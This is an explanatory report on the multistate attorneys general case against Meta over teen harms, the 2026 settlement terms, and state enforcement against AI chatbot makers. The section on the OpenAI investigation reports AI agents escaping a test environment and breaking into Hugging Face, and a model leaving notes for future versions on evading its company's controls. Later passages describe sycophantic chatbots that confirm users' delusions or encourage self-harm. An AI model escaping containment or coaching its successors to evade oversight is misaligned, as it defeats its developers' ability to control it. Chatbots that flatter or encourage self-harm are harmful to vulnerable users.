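# The 2023 multistate attorneys general suit against Meta and state enforcement against AI chatbot makers

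## How the attorneys general built the 2023 case against Meta

Thirty-three state attorneys general jointly sued Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in a federal court in California on 24 October 2023. They alleged that Meta had designed both services to hold the attention of children and teenagers, had misled the public about the harm, and had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Other states brought their own cases. The joint case went to trial in August 2026 and ended within days in a settlement with 47 states. By then attorneys general had also begun to use their consumer laws against AI chatbot makers.

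### The office and the laws it enforces

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and is elected by voters in most states. Attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them on behalf of the state without waiting for an injured person to bring a case. In a multistate action, several offices investigate or sue together and share evidence, staff and costs, but each state remains a separate party and can settle alone or leave. In the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026), Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman cited the tobacco settlement of the 1990s and the later cases against opioid companies as precedents.

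The states' main tool is the consumer protection statute, a state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that the company said or omitted something in a way likely to mislead an ordinary consumer on a point that matters to consumers' choices. Requirements vary by state. Colorado, for example, must also prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. But in most states the attorney general need not show that any particular person believed the statement or was harmed by it, so a deception claim does not require proof that Instagram injured a named child. Evidence of injury still helps to show that an assurance of safety was false, and judges weigh it when they set penalties.

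An unfairness claim targets the practice itself, whatever the company said about it. Many states follow the federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under this test, the state must prove harm to consumers as a group.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law, applies to online services aimed at children under 13 and to general services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Operators must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is the main enforcer, but 15 U.S.C. 6504 also lets a state attorney general sue on behalf of the state's residents for an order to stop the practice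 and for damages or restitution. The attorney general must notify the FTC, which may intervene, and cannot sue a company over a violation while the FTC has its own case pending on the same matter. The section provides for these suits only in federal court.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits all such cases. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided, so a state cannot easily sue Instagram over a user's post about dieting. It does not protect Meta's own statements in the same way, because Meta wrote them. Its application to product design is less clear, and the parties fought over it for years. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes the focus on design and alleged deception as a deliberate strategy to avoid Section 230.

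### The investigation of 2021

Attorneys general were watching Instagram before the press published any internal company material. Meta, then called Facebook, had announced a version of the app for younger children. It dropped the plan after attorneys general, legislators and children's groups objected, according to Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023).

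In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that teenagers in the same research had found Instagram helpful with most of the problems the researchers asked about. The studies relied on teenagers' self-reports, which are weak evidence that the app caused their distress. The studies are much better evidence of what Meta's staff had told their managers, which is more useful for a deception claim.

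SuperTalk Mississippi's *Fitch joins nationwide investigation into Instagram's impact on young people* records that 52 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of a Senate subcommittee in October, before Haugen's hearing there. On 18 November they announced their own investigation. Its starting point was Meta's own documents, which Herbert Slatery of Tennessee cited in the Tennessee Attorney General's *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram's Impact on Young People* (2021). The National Law Review reported at the time that the investigators wanted to know which techniques Meta used to make young people open the app more often and stay longer, and what harm followed.

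According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), eight states led the work: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont. North Carolina was not one of them but sat on the investigation's executive committee, according to *Attorney General Josh Stein Leads Nationwide Instagram Investigation* (North Carolina Attorney General, 2021).

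An attorney general can obtain a company's internal records before suing, which a private plaintiff usually cannot do. The office uses a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena but in most states requires neither a pending lawsuit nor a judge's prior approval. The company must hand over documents, answer written questions or send employees to testify under oath. It can ask a court to narrow the demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the state can ask a court to enforce the demand. Offices in a multistate action normally sign confidentiality agreements so that they can share what each obtains.

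Haugen's documents let the investigators request specific studies and related emails instead of guessing what existed. The investigation still took almost two years.

### The complaint of October 2023

The states alleged a four-part scheme, which Wilson Sonsini's *Coalition of States Sues Meta for Alleged Harms to Children and Teens* (2023) summarizes from the complaint. They said Meta built a business on young users' time and attention, designed manipulative features while assuring the public that they were safe, published reports that understated how often users were harmed, and kept the features even after its own research showed they were harmful.

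The complaint contained one COPPA claim shared by all the plaintiffs, followed by deception and unfairness claims under each state's own law. California, for instance, sued under its False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law.

The features under attack were mostly ordinary parts of the apps:

- recommendation algorithms, which choose the next post and, on the states' account, deliver rewards at unpredictable intervals, much as a slot machine does;
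- infinite scroll and autoplay, which remove the natural points at which a user might stop;
- notifications, which call users back to the app, including at school and at night;
- posts that disappear after a day, which penalise staying away;
- "like" counts, which invite teenagers to compare themselves with others;
- visual filters that imitate the results of cosmetic surgery.

Attorneys general who sued separately made largely the same complaints. The D.C. Attorney General (2023) described users seeking a "hit" of dopamine, and the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) gave "incessant" notifications their own heading.

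To support the deception claims, the states needed specific statements by Meta and evidence contradicting each one. One statement came from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who told a Senate subcommittee in December 2021 that he did not believe research showed the company's products to be "addictive". Meta's researchers had earlier written that teenagers described their Instagram use with an "addicts narrative", in which they knew they spent too long on it but felt unable to stop. This was not a clinical finding, and Mosseri could answer that the research did not show addiction in the medical sense. The states replied that parents do not understand the word "addictive" in that sense.

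The attorneys general also challenged statistics that Meta published. In its public report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up between 0.05% and 0.06% of content views on Instagram. In an internal survey from the same year, about 28% of users said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the previous seven days. These figures can both be true. At Meta's published rate, someone who looks at 2,000 posts in a week would see about one that broke the rules, and users also count as bullying many things that the rules allow. The allegation was essentially that Meta created a misleading impression by publishing the measure that made harm look rare and withholding the other, which is harder to prove than that a published number was false.

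The states also attacked general assurances, such as the one from Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, who told the Senate in September 2021 that the company had created "safe and age-appropriate experiences" for teenagers. They contrasted these assurances with Meta's product decisions. In a trial known internally as Project Daisy, Meta found that hiding "like" counts reduced harmful comparison, but it then made the change optional and left the counts visible by default. Mosseri publicly explained that the change had divided users. Staff had also recommended keeping a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected the advice in 2020, saying that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. These episodes are probably the most damaging in the complaint, since they show executives considering specific risks before making their decisions.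 They are less clear as proof of deception, because a company can call its product safe, reject one safety proposal and still believe what it said.

The COPPA claim depended on whether Meta knew that children under 13 were using Instagram. Meta's terms barred them, and the company presented Instagram as a service for a general audience. In response, the states cited Meta's own records. An internal estimate put the number of American users under 13 at 4 million in 2015. Between early 2019 and mid-2023, Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of under-age users on Instagram but, the states alleged, disabled only a fraction of the accounts. Although a report from another user does not prove a child's age, the number of reports makes it difficult to argue that Meta did not know it had users under 13.

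The federal complaint was heavily redacted when it was filed, so little of this evidence was public at first. Much of it came out in late November. In New Hampshire's separate case, Meta told the court on 22 November that it would not ask to keep any of the state's complaint secret, and the state then filed the full text publicly, as the New Hampshire Attorney General's *Notice of Filing of Unsealed Complaint* (2023) documents.

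### Which claims, which court, which partners

The deception claim suited the evidence best. It rested on Meta's own words, which Section 230 does not cover, and it did not require the states to settle the scientific dispute about social media and mental health. That dispute was a weakness for the states. Even on the eve of trial, the California Attorney General described a correlation, writing that excessive time online "is associated with" depression and anxiety. But a deception claim is limited because a company can in principle cure the deception by changing what it says, while keeping infinite scroll.

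The states wanted changes to the product as well as money, and a court that finds a feature unfair has a direct reason to order the company to change it. But adding unfairness claims meant proving substantial injury and facing a harder fight over Section 230. COPPA was narrower, since it protects only children under 13, but it gave every plaintiff an identical claim with fairly definite duties. The trial plan reflected this difference. Four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) were to try their own consumer protection claims first, while the COPPA claims of all 29 remaining plaintiffs were to go forward together.

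COPPA also gave the coalition a reason to sue in federal court, the only place where states can enforce it. The federal court in northern California was handling the multidistrict litigation on social media and adolescents, a procedure that gathers similar federal cases before one judge for the stages before trial. Joining it let the states draw on evidence that families and school districts were also collecting, but the docket had grown to 3,137 cases by August 2026, and the states waited almost three years for a trial.

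A state that pleads only its own law can usually stay in its own courts, before judges who know the statute, and keep control of the timetable. New Mexico, which sued alone in December 2023, had already won orders for $942 million when the federal trial opened. When states sue separately, a bad ruling on Section 230 in one court also would not end the cases elsewhere. A separate suit in federal court gives a state less independence, because it can still be part of a larger proceeding. The Florida Attorney General's *Amended Complaint* carries the case number of the same multidistrict litigation in California.

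The states that led the investigation did not all join the same lawsuit. California, Kentucky, Nebraska and New Jersey signed the joint complaint. Florida filed its own federal case, and Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont sued in their own state courts.

A bipartisan coalition let the states share the cost of the case. New Jersey alone reported thousands of hours of investigation, and a small office could not have matched Meta's lawyers for long. Having both parties involved could also help the suit survive changes of party in individual offices. Virginia joined under a Republican attorney general and was still in the suit under his Democratic successor. In return, each state gives up some freedom of action, because dozens of offices have to agree on a theory of the case and later on the terms they will accept.

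### How many states sued

The 42 attorneys general who sued Meta did not all file together. Thirty-three joined the complaint in federal court in California, and Florida filed a separate federal case. Eight more, including the District of Columbia's, sued in their local courts, according to *California Leads Group of 33 Attorneys General in Lawsuit Against Meta* (McLaughlin, 2023), which took the count from California's announcement. Accounts of the filing give different totals, mainly because they count different things. Justia's *42 States Sue Meta Alleging Social Media Platforms Are Addictive* puts all 42 in the California case. Ortutay and Chan count nine attorneys general who sued in their own states, where other reports count eight, probably because they include Florida. The 42 do not include New Mexico or Montana, which brought its own federal case in Billings.

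By the time of the trial, the joint case had 29 plaintiffs, down from 33. Georgia, Michigan, Missouri and North Dakota are missing from the list in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Three years after filing, bipartisan trial begins against Meta for addictive features* (2026). The coalition gave no public reason for their absence.

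## How the case survived Meta's defences and what the settlement requires

Meta tried three times to end the states' case before trial. It first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Oakland, to dismiss the complaint, then asked her to rule in its favour on the evidence, and finally went to an appeals court. All three failed, although the first removed much of the unfairness claim.

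### The motion to dismiss, October 2024

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law. Gonzalez Rogers held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the alleged campaign of deception fitted "readily" within the states' consumer laws. The deception claims therefore proceeded, as did the COPPA claims. Tech Policy Press' *Social media lawsuits by state attorneys general surmount Section 230, other challenges* reports that a Massachusetts state court let that state's similar claims proceed in the same week.

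The unfairness claims fared worse. Gonzalez Rogers found that Section 230 protected most of the features the states called unfair, and she let those claims rest on only three: filters that alter a user's appearance, tools for restricting time on the apps, and Instagram's function for switching between up to five accounts. The claims could not rest on recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, disappearing posts or "like" counts.

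The division broadly depends on whose material a feature handles. A feed arranges posts that other people wrote, which is a publisher's work, while a cosmetic filter is Meta's own tool. The states had tried to avoid this distinction by alleging that unpredictable rewards harm teenagers whatever the posts contain, for example by keeping them awake, but the argument did not save their unfairness claim against the algorithms.

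Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss claims that Meta had failed to warn users of known risks of addiction, and those claims could concern any feature, including the protected ones. A company can give a warning without changing which posts it shows, so a duty to warn interferes much less with publishing. The states could still argue that Meta should have told parents what it knew about infinite scroll, even though they could not attack the feature itself as an unfair practice.

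### Summary judgment, June 2026

After both sides exchange evidence, a judge can decide a claim without a trial if the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter. Meta asked for such a ruling on every claim. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 29 June in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Meta made seven arguments against the deception claims. It argued that social media addiction does not exist, so denying it cannot be false, that the research is too uncertain for anyone to have lied knowingly, and that the states had no evidence that the statements misled anyone. The other four arguments were about the kind of statement. Meta said that the law protects what a company tells the government when petitioning it, that some remarks were unrelated to commerce, that others were opinions, and that others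 were "puffery", meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. The petitioning argument mattered because three of the four statements about addiction that the judge discussed came from testimony to Congress. The fourth was a 2018 statement to the BBC that Meta never set out to make its products addictive.

Meta pointed out that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a disorder. Gonzalez Rogers answered that one manual dated from 2013 and predated more than a decade of research, and that Meta's denials had not referred to a diagnosis. A reasonable person could take the denials to mean that Meta did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively and to their detriment. A jury could find from Meta's own records that this was untrue. In a 2023 Instagram presentation, 56% of the teenagers surveyed reported difficulty managing their time on social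 media. Zuckerberg agreed under oath that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Problematic use is a looser idea than addiction, but the judge declined to separate the terms because researchers and Meta's staff used them interchangeably.

This was a limited win for the states, because one disputed statement is enough for a deception claim to proceed, and they had put forward more than a hundred without settling which ones they would rely on. The judge ordered them to choose before trial. Meta also objected that some statements were too old to sue over. But agreements between Meta and the states in 2021 and 2023 had paused the time limits, and Meta had not shown which statements still fell outside them.

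The states won part of their COPPA claim before trial. Meta did not dispute that it had not met the law's requirements for notice and parental consent, because it argued that it did not have to. Whether the law applied to Meta was left for trial.

### Meta's account of causation and safety

Meta maintained that its actions were "reasonable and lawful at all times", according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). It argued that the states could not show that Instagram or Facebook causes addiction, even if the condition exists. This argument is serious against the unfairness claims, which require proof of injury, but weaker against a claim that Meta concealed what its staff believed.

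Meta also relied on its safety record. It had offered time reminders and, from September 2024, accounts with stricter default settings for teenagers. To find children under 13, it suspended Facebook accounts whose owners tried to change their birth date to one that made them under 13, had staff review reports from other users, and searched for other accounts belonging to children it had already identified. After the June ruling, Meta said the evidence would show its "longstanding commitment to supporting young people", GDN Online reported. The states answered that users could easily dismiss the time reminders. The work on under-age accounts helped Meta show that it had made an effort, but also showed that the company knew children under 13 were using its services.

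### Two jury losses and how penalties multiply

Meta had lost two jury trials by the time of the Oakland trial. In one, a woman sued Meta and Google in state court in Los Angeles, saying that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her at a young age. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June 2026 and rejected the companies' Section 230 argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Negligence requires proof that the defendant's conduct harmed the plaintiff, so the jury accepted that the companies had harmed this woman, but it did not decide whether the apps harm teenagers in general.

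The New Mexico case was closer to the multistate one. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about safety and of exposing children to sexual exploitation, and a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The court later ordered another $567 million in relief. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dates the resulting judgment of nearly $1 billion to August 2026, the month of the Oakland trial.

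New Mexico's consumer law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so $375 million represents 75,000 violations at the maximum. The total depends mainly on what a court counts as one violation, which might be each false statement, each user who saw it, or each time a user saw it.

The theoretical maximum of $1.4 trillion in Oakland came from the same kind of multiplication. California's two consumer laws, for example, each allow up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation of each law for each of a million teenagers, the maximum would be $5 billion. Counting a hundred statements separately for each teenager would raise it to $500 billion. Colorado allows up to $20,000 per violation, so the same counts would produce larger totals there.

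No judge was likely to order anything close to $1.4 trillion, which is about six years of Meta's advertising revenue at its mid-2026 rate. Judges have wide discretion below the maximum, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the New Mexico jury had counted tens of thousands of violations in a state of about 2 million people, so a very large penalty in California or New Jersey was a realistic risk.

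### The appeal and the trial

Meta's last attempt to avoid trial was an appeal based on Section 230. Federal appeals normally wait for a final judgment, but a company that regards Section 230 as protection from being sued at all has a reason to want an answer before trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal on 10 August 2026 and refused to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). The dismissal did not amount to approval of the lower court's ruling, and the settlement ended the states' case before a higher court could review how Gonzalez Rogers had applied Section 230.

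The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August and covered four states' consumer protection claims and all 29 states' COPPA claims. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, describes it as a bellwether trial, which tests a few plaintiffs' claims to indicate how the rest might fare. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers would have heard its findings and then decided the case herself. She had already rejected most of Meta's arguments, but the states faced a long appeal over Section 230 even if they won.

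The first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had become a critic of its safety work. Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert before the case settled, the Daily Journal reported. Meta signed the agreement on 25 August, a week after the trial opened. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, during most of the litigation.

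### What Meta will pay

Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on 26 August, the same day the parties filed it. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement, including many that had never sued in her court. Meta denied liability and admitted no wrongdoing, and the states gave up their claims over the alleged conduct.

The announcements gave different totals. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) spoke of up to $17 billion, while Meta put the payment at about $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payment schedules attached to the agreement:

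| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed, in ten annual instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Contingent, in ten annual instalments | $5.02 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $75 million |
| Separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' data | $459 million |
| **Maximum total** | **$17.21 billion** |

The guaranteed part is about $12.2 billion. Meta's higher figure may include a separate deal with Texas, which is roughly large enough to explain the difference.

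Meta must pay the contingent $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits and night blocks, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an independent audit. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states at least as much as Meta's contingent payments. Snap's profits are far below that threshold, so in practice it would have to accept the limits but not make the payments.

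The guaranteed payments are modest for Meta. One year's instalments, about $1.17 billion, equal less than two days of its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The product changes may cost it more, because Meta earns money from the time people spend on its apps.

### Age checks and the auditor

None of the limits on teenagers will work if Meta treats them as adults. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, Meta must apply age checks to every covered user in the participating states, and it must keep below set error rates. The rates measure the share of real teenagers whom Meta wrongly classifies as 18 or over:

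| Method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed from another company | 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| Built by Meta | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Built by Meta | 2 years | 5% | 10% |

A licensed method may wrongly classify up to 30 of every 1,000 fifteen-year-olds as adults, and Meta's own method up to 70 in its first year. Meta may choose the looser standard, but it then loses a presumption that it has complied. A new user who claims to be an adult gets teenage settings after 14 days unless Meta has assessed their age.

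The settlement sets separate rules for children under 13. The states had accused Meta of disabling only a fraction of the accounts that other users reported as under-age. Within six months, Meta must presume that a reported user is under 13 if the account shows no reliable sign of age, unless it has good evidence that the report was malicious. It must also build a model to detect children under 13 and run it on all accounts within two years.

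An independent auditor will check compliance for five years, according to Fortune (2026). The auditor can examine Meta's data and systems and question its staff, but cannot obtain legally privileged material. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publishes summaries, while the courts can still enforce the terms, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. This gives the states information about the company that they previously had to subpoena. For instance, Meta must hand over annual figures on how well it detects multiple accounts belonging to one teenager.

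### A 15-year-old's day

The rules are easiest to follow through an example. Suppose a 15-year-old in Ohio uses Meta's apps like this on a school day in the spring of 2027, with the default settings in place:

| Time | Activity | Minutes counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 am | 20 minutes on Instagram | 20 | 20 |
| Noon | 10 minutes on Instagram | 10 | 30 |
| 4 pm | 30 minutes on Facebook | 30 | 60 |
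| 5 pm | 45 minutes messaging friends | 0 | 60 |
| 7 pm | 30 minutes on Instagram | 30 | 90 |
| 8 pm | One 25-minute video | 0 | 90 |
| 9 pm | 30 minutes on Instagram | 30 | 120 |

Meta mutes most notifications during school hours, 8 am to 3 pm, but she can still open the app at lunch unless a parent has blocked it. She sees a notice whenever she scrolls for 15 minutes without stopping, and Meta interrupts her with a longer pause when her total reaches 60 minutes and again at 90.

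At 9:30 pm she reaches the two-hour limit, and both apps lock. She has spent 190 minutes on Meta's apps by then, but only 120 counted towards the limit. She can still use messaging and watch videos of at least 22 minutes, because neither counts, but Meta may not suggest that she do either. A second account would give her no extra time if she had linked it to the first or if Meta's software identified it as hers, because the accounts would share one allowance.

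Push notifications stop at 10 pm, apart from urgent security notices. Her two-hour allowance resets at midnight, but the night block begins then too, so she cannot use the new allowance until 6 am. Only a parent can loosen these limits, and Meta must first ask whether the change should last for the day, a week, 30 days or until the parent reverses it.

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent terms, the night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am, which rules out her early-morning scrolling, and each Meta app will have its own 60-minute limit within the two-hour total. Instagram would then lock at 9:20 pm, 20 minutes into her last session, although she would still have half an hour left on Facebook before the 10 pm block. Similar limits on the other services would stop her simply switching to them. Meta (2026) publicly argues for including its rivals because teenagers restricted on one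 app move to another. That is a fair point about a settlement with one company, but Meta also gains if its competitors face the same restrictions.

The payments run for ten years, and Meta says most of the other terms do too. But the two-hour limit and the midnight block expire after five years unless the competitors' participation triggers the stricter version.

Several other terms cover features that the 2024 ruling had excluded from the unfairness claims. Meta must hide "like" counts from teenagers unless a parent decides otherwise, let parents switch off autoplay, and offer a chronological feed of accounts that the teenager follows. Section 230 might have prevented a judge from ordering these changes after a trial, but a court can approve them in a settlement if they fall within the general scope of the complaint. Meta must also stop teenagers from using cosmetic-surgery filters and must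 not make further deceptive statements about its safety features.

Béjar does not think this goes far enough. In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, he compared the time limit to rationing alcohol or cigarettes and argued that the recommendations themselves can be addictive. The chronological feed addresses part of that complaint, but only if teenagers or their parents choose it.

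### The states that stayed out

Texas, Florida and New Mexico did not join the multistate settlement, and Florida objected to it. Texas announced its own deal the same day, for more than $1 billion. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* describes product terms in the Texas deal much like those in the larger settlement, including the two-hour limit and the midnight block.

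New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, regards the settlement as weaker than what his state won, Fortune reported. On money alone, his view is reasonable, since New Mexico's $942 million comes to roughly $440 per resident, while the multistate settlement is worth at most about $60 per resident, spread over ten years. But New Mexico had to win at trial and may still have to defend the result on appeal. The states in the settlement have a fixed payment schedule, and the first guaranteed instalment was due by 26 September 2026, at least for states whose own courts had entered the judgment.

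As of early December 2026, the main product deadlines have not passed. Meta has until late December to introduce the pauses and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to add the new checks for under-13s.

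## From the 2025 warning letters to lawsuits against chatbot makers

The Meta case was still a year from trial when attorneys general began acting against the makers of AI chatbots, programs that converse with users in ordinary language. The attorneys general first issued public warnings, then demanded documents, and then sued. By late November 2026, eleven states had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Kentucky had sued a smaller company, Character Technologies.

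### The warnings of 2025

Forty-four attorneys general signed a letter to chatbot makers on 25 August 2025. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported on a leaked Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say to children. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* quotes one of the policies, under which it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti said that a company can fix an algorithm that goes wrong, but that approving such conversations in advance is different. Like the Instagram papers, the leaked document gave the states evidence from inside the company. The attorneys general also cited cases in which other chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers towards suicide and murder.

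Skrmetti's office named 13 recipients, from large developers such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to companies that offer artificial friends or partners, such as Character Technologies and Replika. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025) lists only 12 and leaves out Character Technologies, which Kentucky sued less than five months later.

The signatories themselves drew the connection with social media, writing that those platforms had harmed children "in part because government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough" and adding, "Lesson learned." They warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it", and argued that conduct that would be illegal for a person is not excusable just because a machine does it.

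The letter had no legal force, and the National Association of Attorneys General, which sent it, acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. But companies that receive such a letter will find it harder to claim later that they did not know of the risk, which matters in states where penalties depend on whether a violation was wilful. Replika replied that it had designed its service only for adults and that the conduct described in the letter was "indefensible on any AI platform". Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media.

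In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies again, this time about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, and the attorneys general feared that it would confirm a disturbed person's false beliefs or encourage someone who was considering suicide. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety tests before release, audits by outsiders who could publish without the company's approval, and notices to users who had received harmful outputs. The letter was still only a request, but it described the supposed defect much more exactly than the August letter had. The same defect is central to the lawsuits that eight states filed in October 2026.

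### The investigation of OpenAI

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The states had used the same kind of power to get Meta's internal records, but they announced that investigation publicly and have disclosed much less about this one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) describes the requests only as covering "a wide range of topics". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI did not confirm which other states were taking part, and the Associated Press (2026) asked a dozen attorneys general for details and received no reply. Forty-two attorneys general also sued Meta in 2023, but without a list of the coalition's members, it is impossible to tell how far the two groups overlap.

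OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the states. It pointed to software that estimates a user's age, tools for parents, and safeguards that direct people in difficulty to real-world help.

The states' questions widened that summer. In July, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated the next day, covers records on how OpenAI keeps its tests safe and on any recommendations for further safeguards, as well as reports that a model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself,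 on how to escape the company's controls.

Iowa was already preparing for a possible lawsuit before the subpoena. On 29 April, Bird's office asked a state council for permission to hire a private law firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, on a contingent fee, which the firm collects only if the state recovers money. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) gave as one reason that the claims were "novel and complex" and that no court had decided similar ones. A contingent fee lets a small office take on an expensive case without the cost-sharing that the Meta coalition relied on.

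### Kentucky against Character Technologies

The main state cases of 2026 are all in state courts:

| Filed | State | Defendants | Court | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Kentucky | Character Technologies and its two founders | Franklin Circuit Court | Consumer protection, data and privacy laws; unjust enrichment |
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Circuit court, Highlands County | Consumer protection law; public nuisance; negligence |
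| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection laws |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance |
| 17 November | Oregon | OpenAI | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Unlawful Trade Practices Act |

Character Technologies' Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them. According to Kentucky, it has more than 20 million monthly users. Some characters imitated figures from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol*, while others claimed to be therapists or doctors. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman alleged in his *Complaint* (2026) that the chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations, encouraged self-harm and drug use, and isolated children from other people. He cited a *60 Minutes* report about a girl named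 Juliana, who told the chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself. The app did not alert her parents or seek help.

To support the deception claim, Coleman contrasted the company's assurances with what its founders allegedly knew. In early 2024 its website stated that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Both founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google kept from the public because of unresolved safety concerns. Shazeer later explained that large companies worry about products "that can say anything" and that a start-up could move faster. This is good evidence that he knew of the general risk, but it is weaker than Meta's research on its own users, which the states had in their case against Meta. Stronger evidence may still be secret, because Kentucky redacted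 passages that rely on documents the company provided in confidence.

Character Technologies had changed the service several times before the suit. In October 2024 it added a suicide-prevention message and a notice after an hour of use. It began sending reports to parents in March 2025, and that November it stopped offering open-ended chat to users it identified as under 18. Kentucky replied that the reports showed how long a child had spent with each character but not what the character had said, and that children could still get in by giving a false birth date. In December the company told *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users", a statement Coleman also called deceptive.

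Kentucky asks the court to bar further unfair or deceptive conduct, make the company give up its profits from such conduct, and impose a penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation. Three of the suit's five counts concern children's data, which the company allegedly used to train its model without parents' consent. A COPPA claim would have had to go to federal court, so Coleman based these counts on Kentucky law.

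### Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman

One of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI treats a breach of COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, as a violation of the state's consumer protection law, according to PPC Land. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case from state to federal court.

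James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued over ChatGPT's effect on the general public. He alleged that it had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors dependent on a tool that imitates compassion. He also attacked OpenAI's advertising, which presents ChatGPT as a reliable aid for running a farm or managing health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Uthmeier contrasted such claims with a study by public broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time.

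The claim about reliability goes beyond anything in the Meta case, and part of it is easier to prove, since nobody disputes that chatbots make factual errors. It is less certain that the advertising misled people, because ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes.

Uthmeier sued Altman personally, alleging that Altman himself chose which features to release. Kentucky also sued Character's founders, while the 33 states in the joint Meta case had sued only companies. A founder who may have to pay has more reason to settle, but the state must also prove that the founder personally took part in the conduct.

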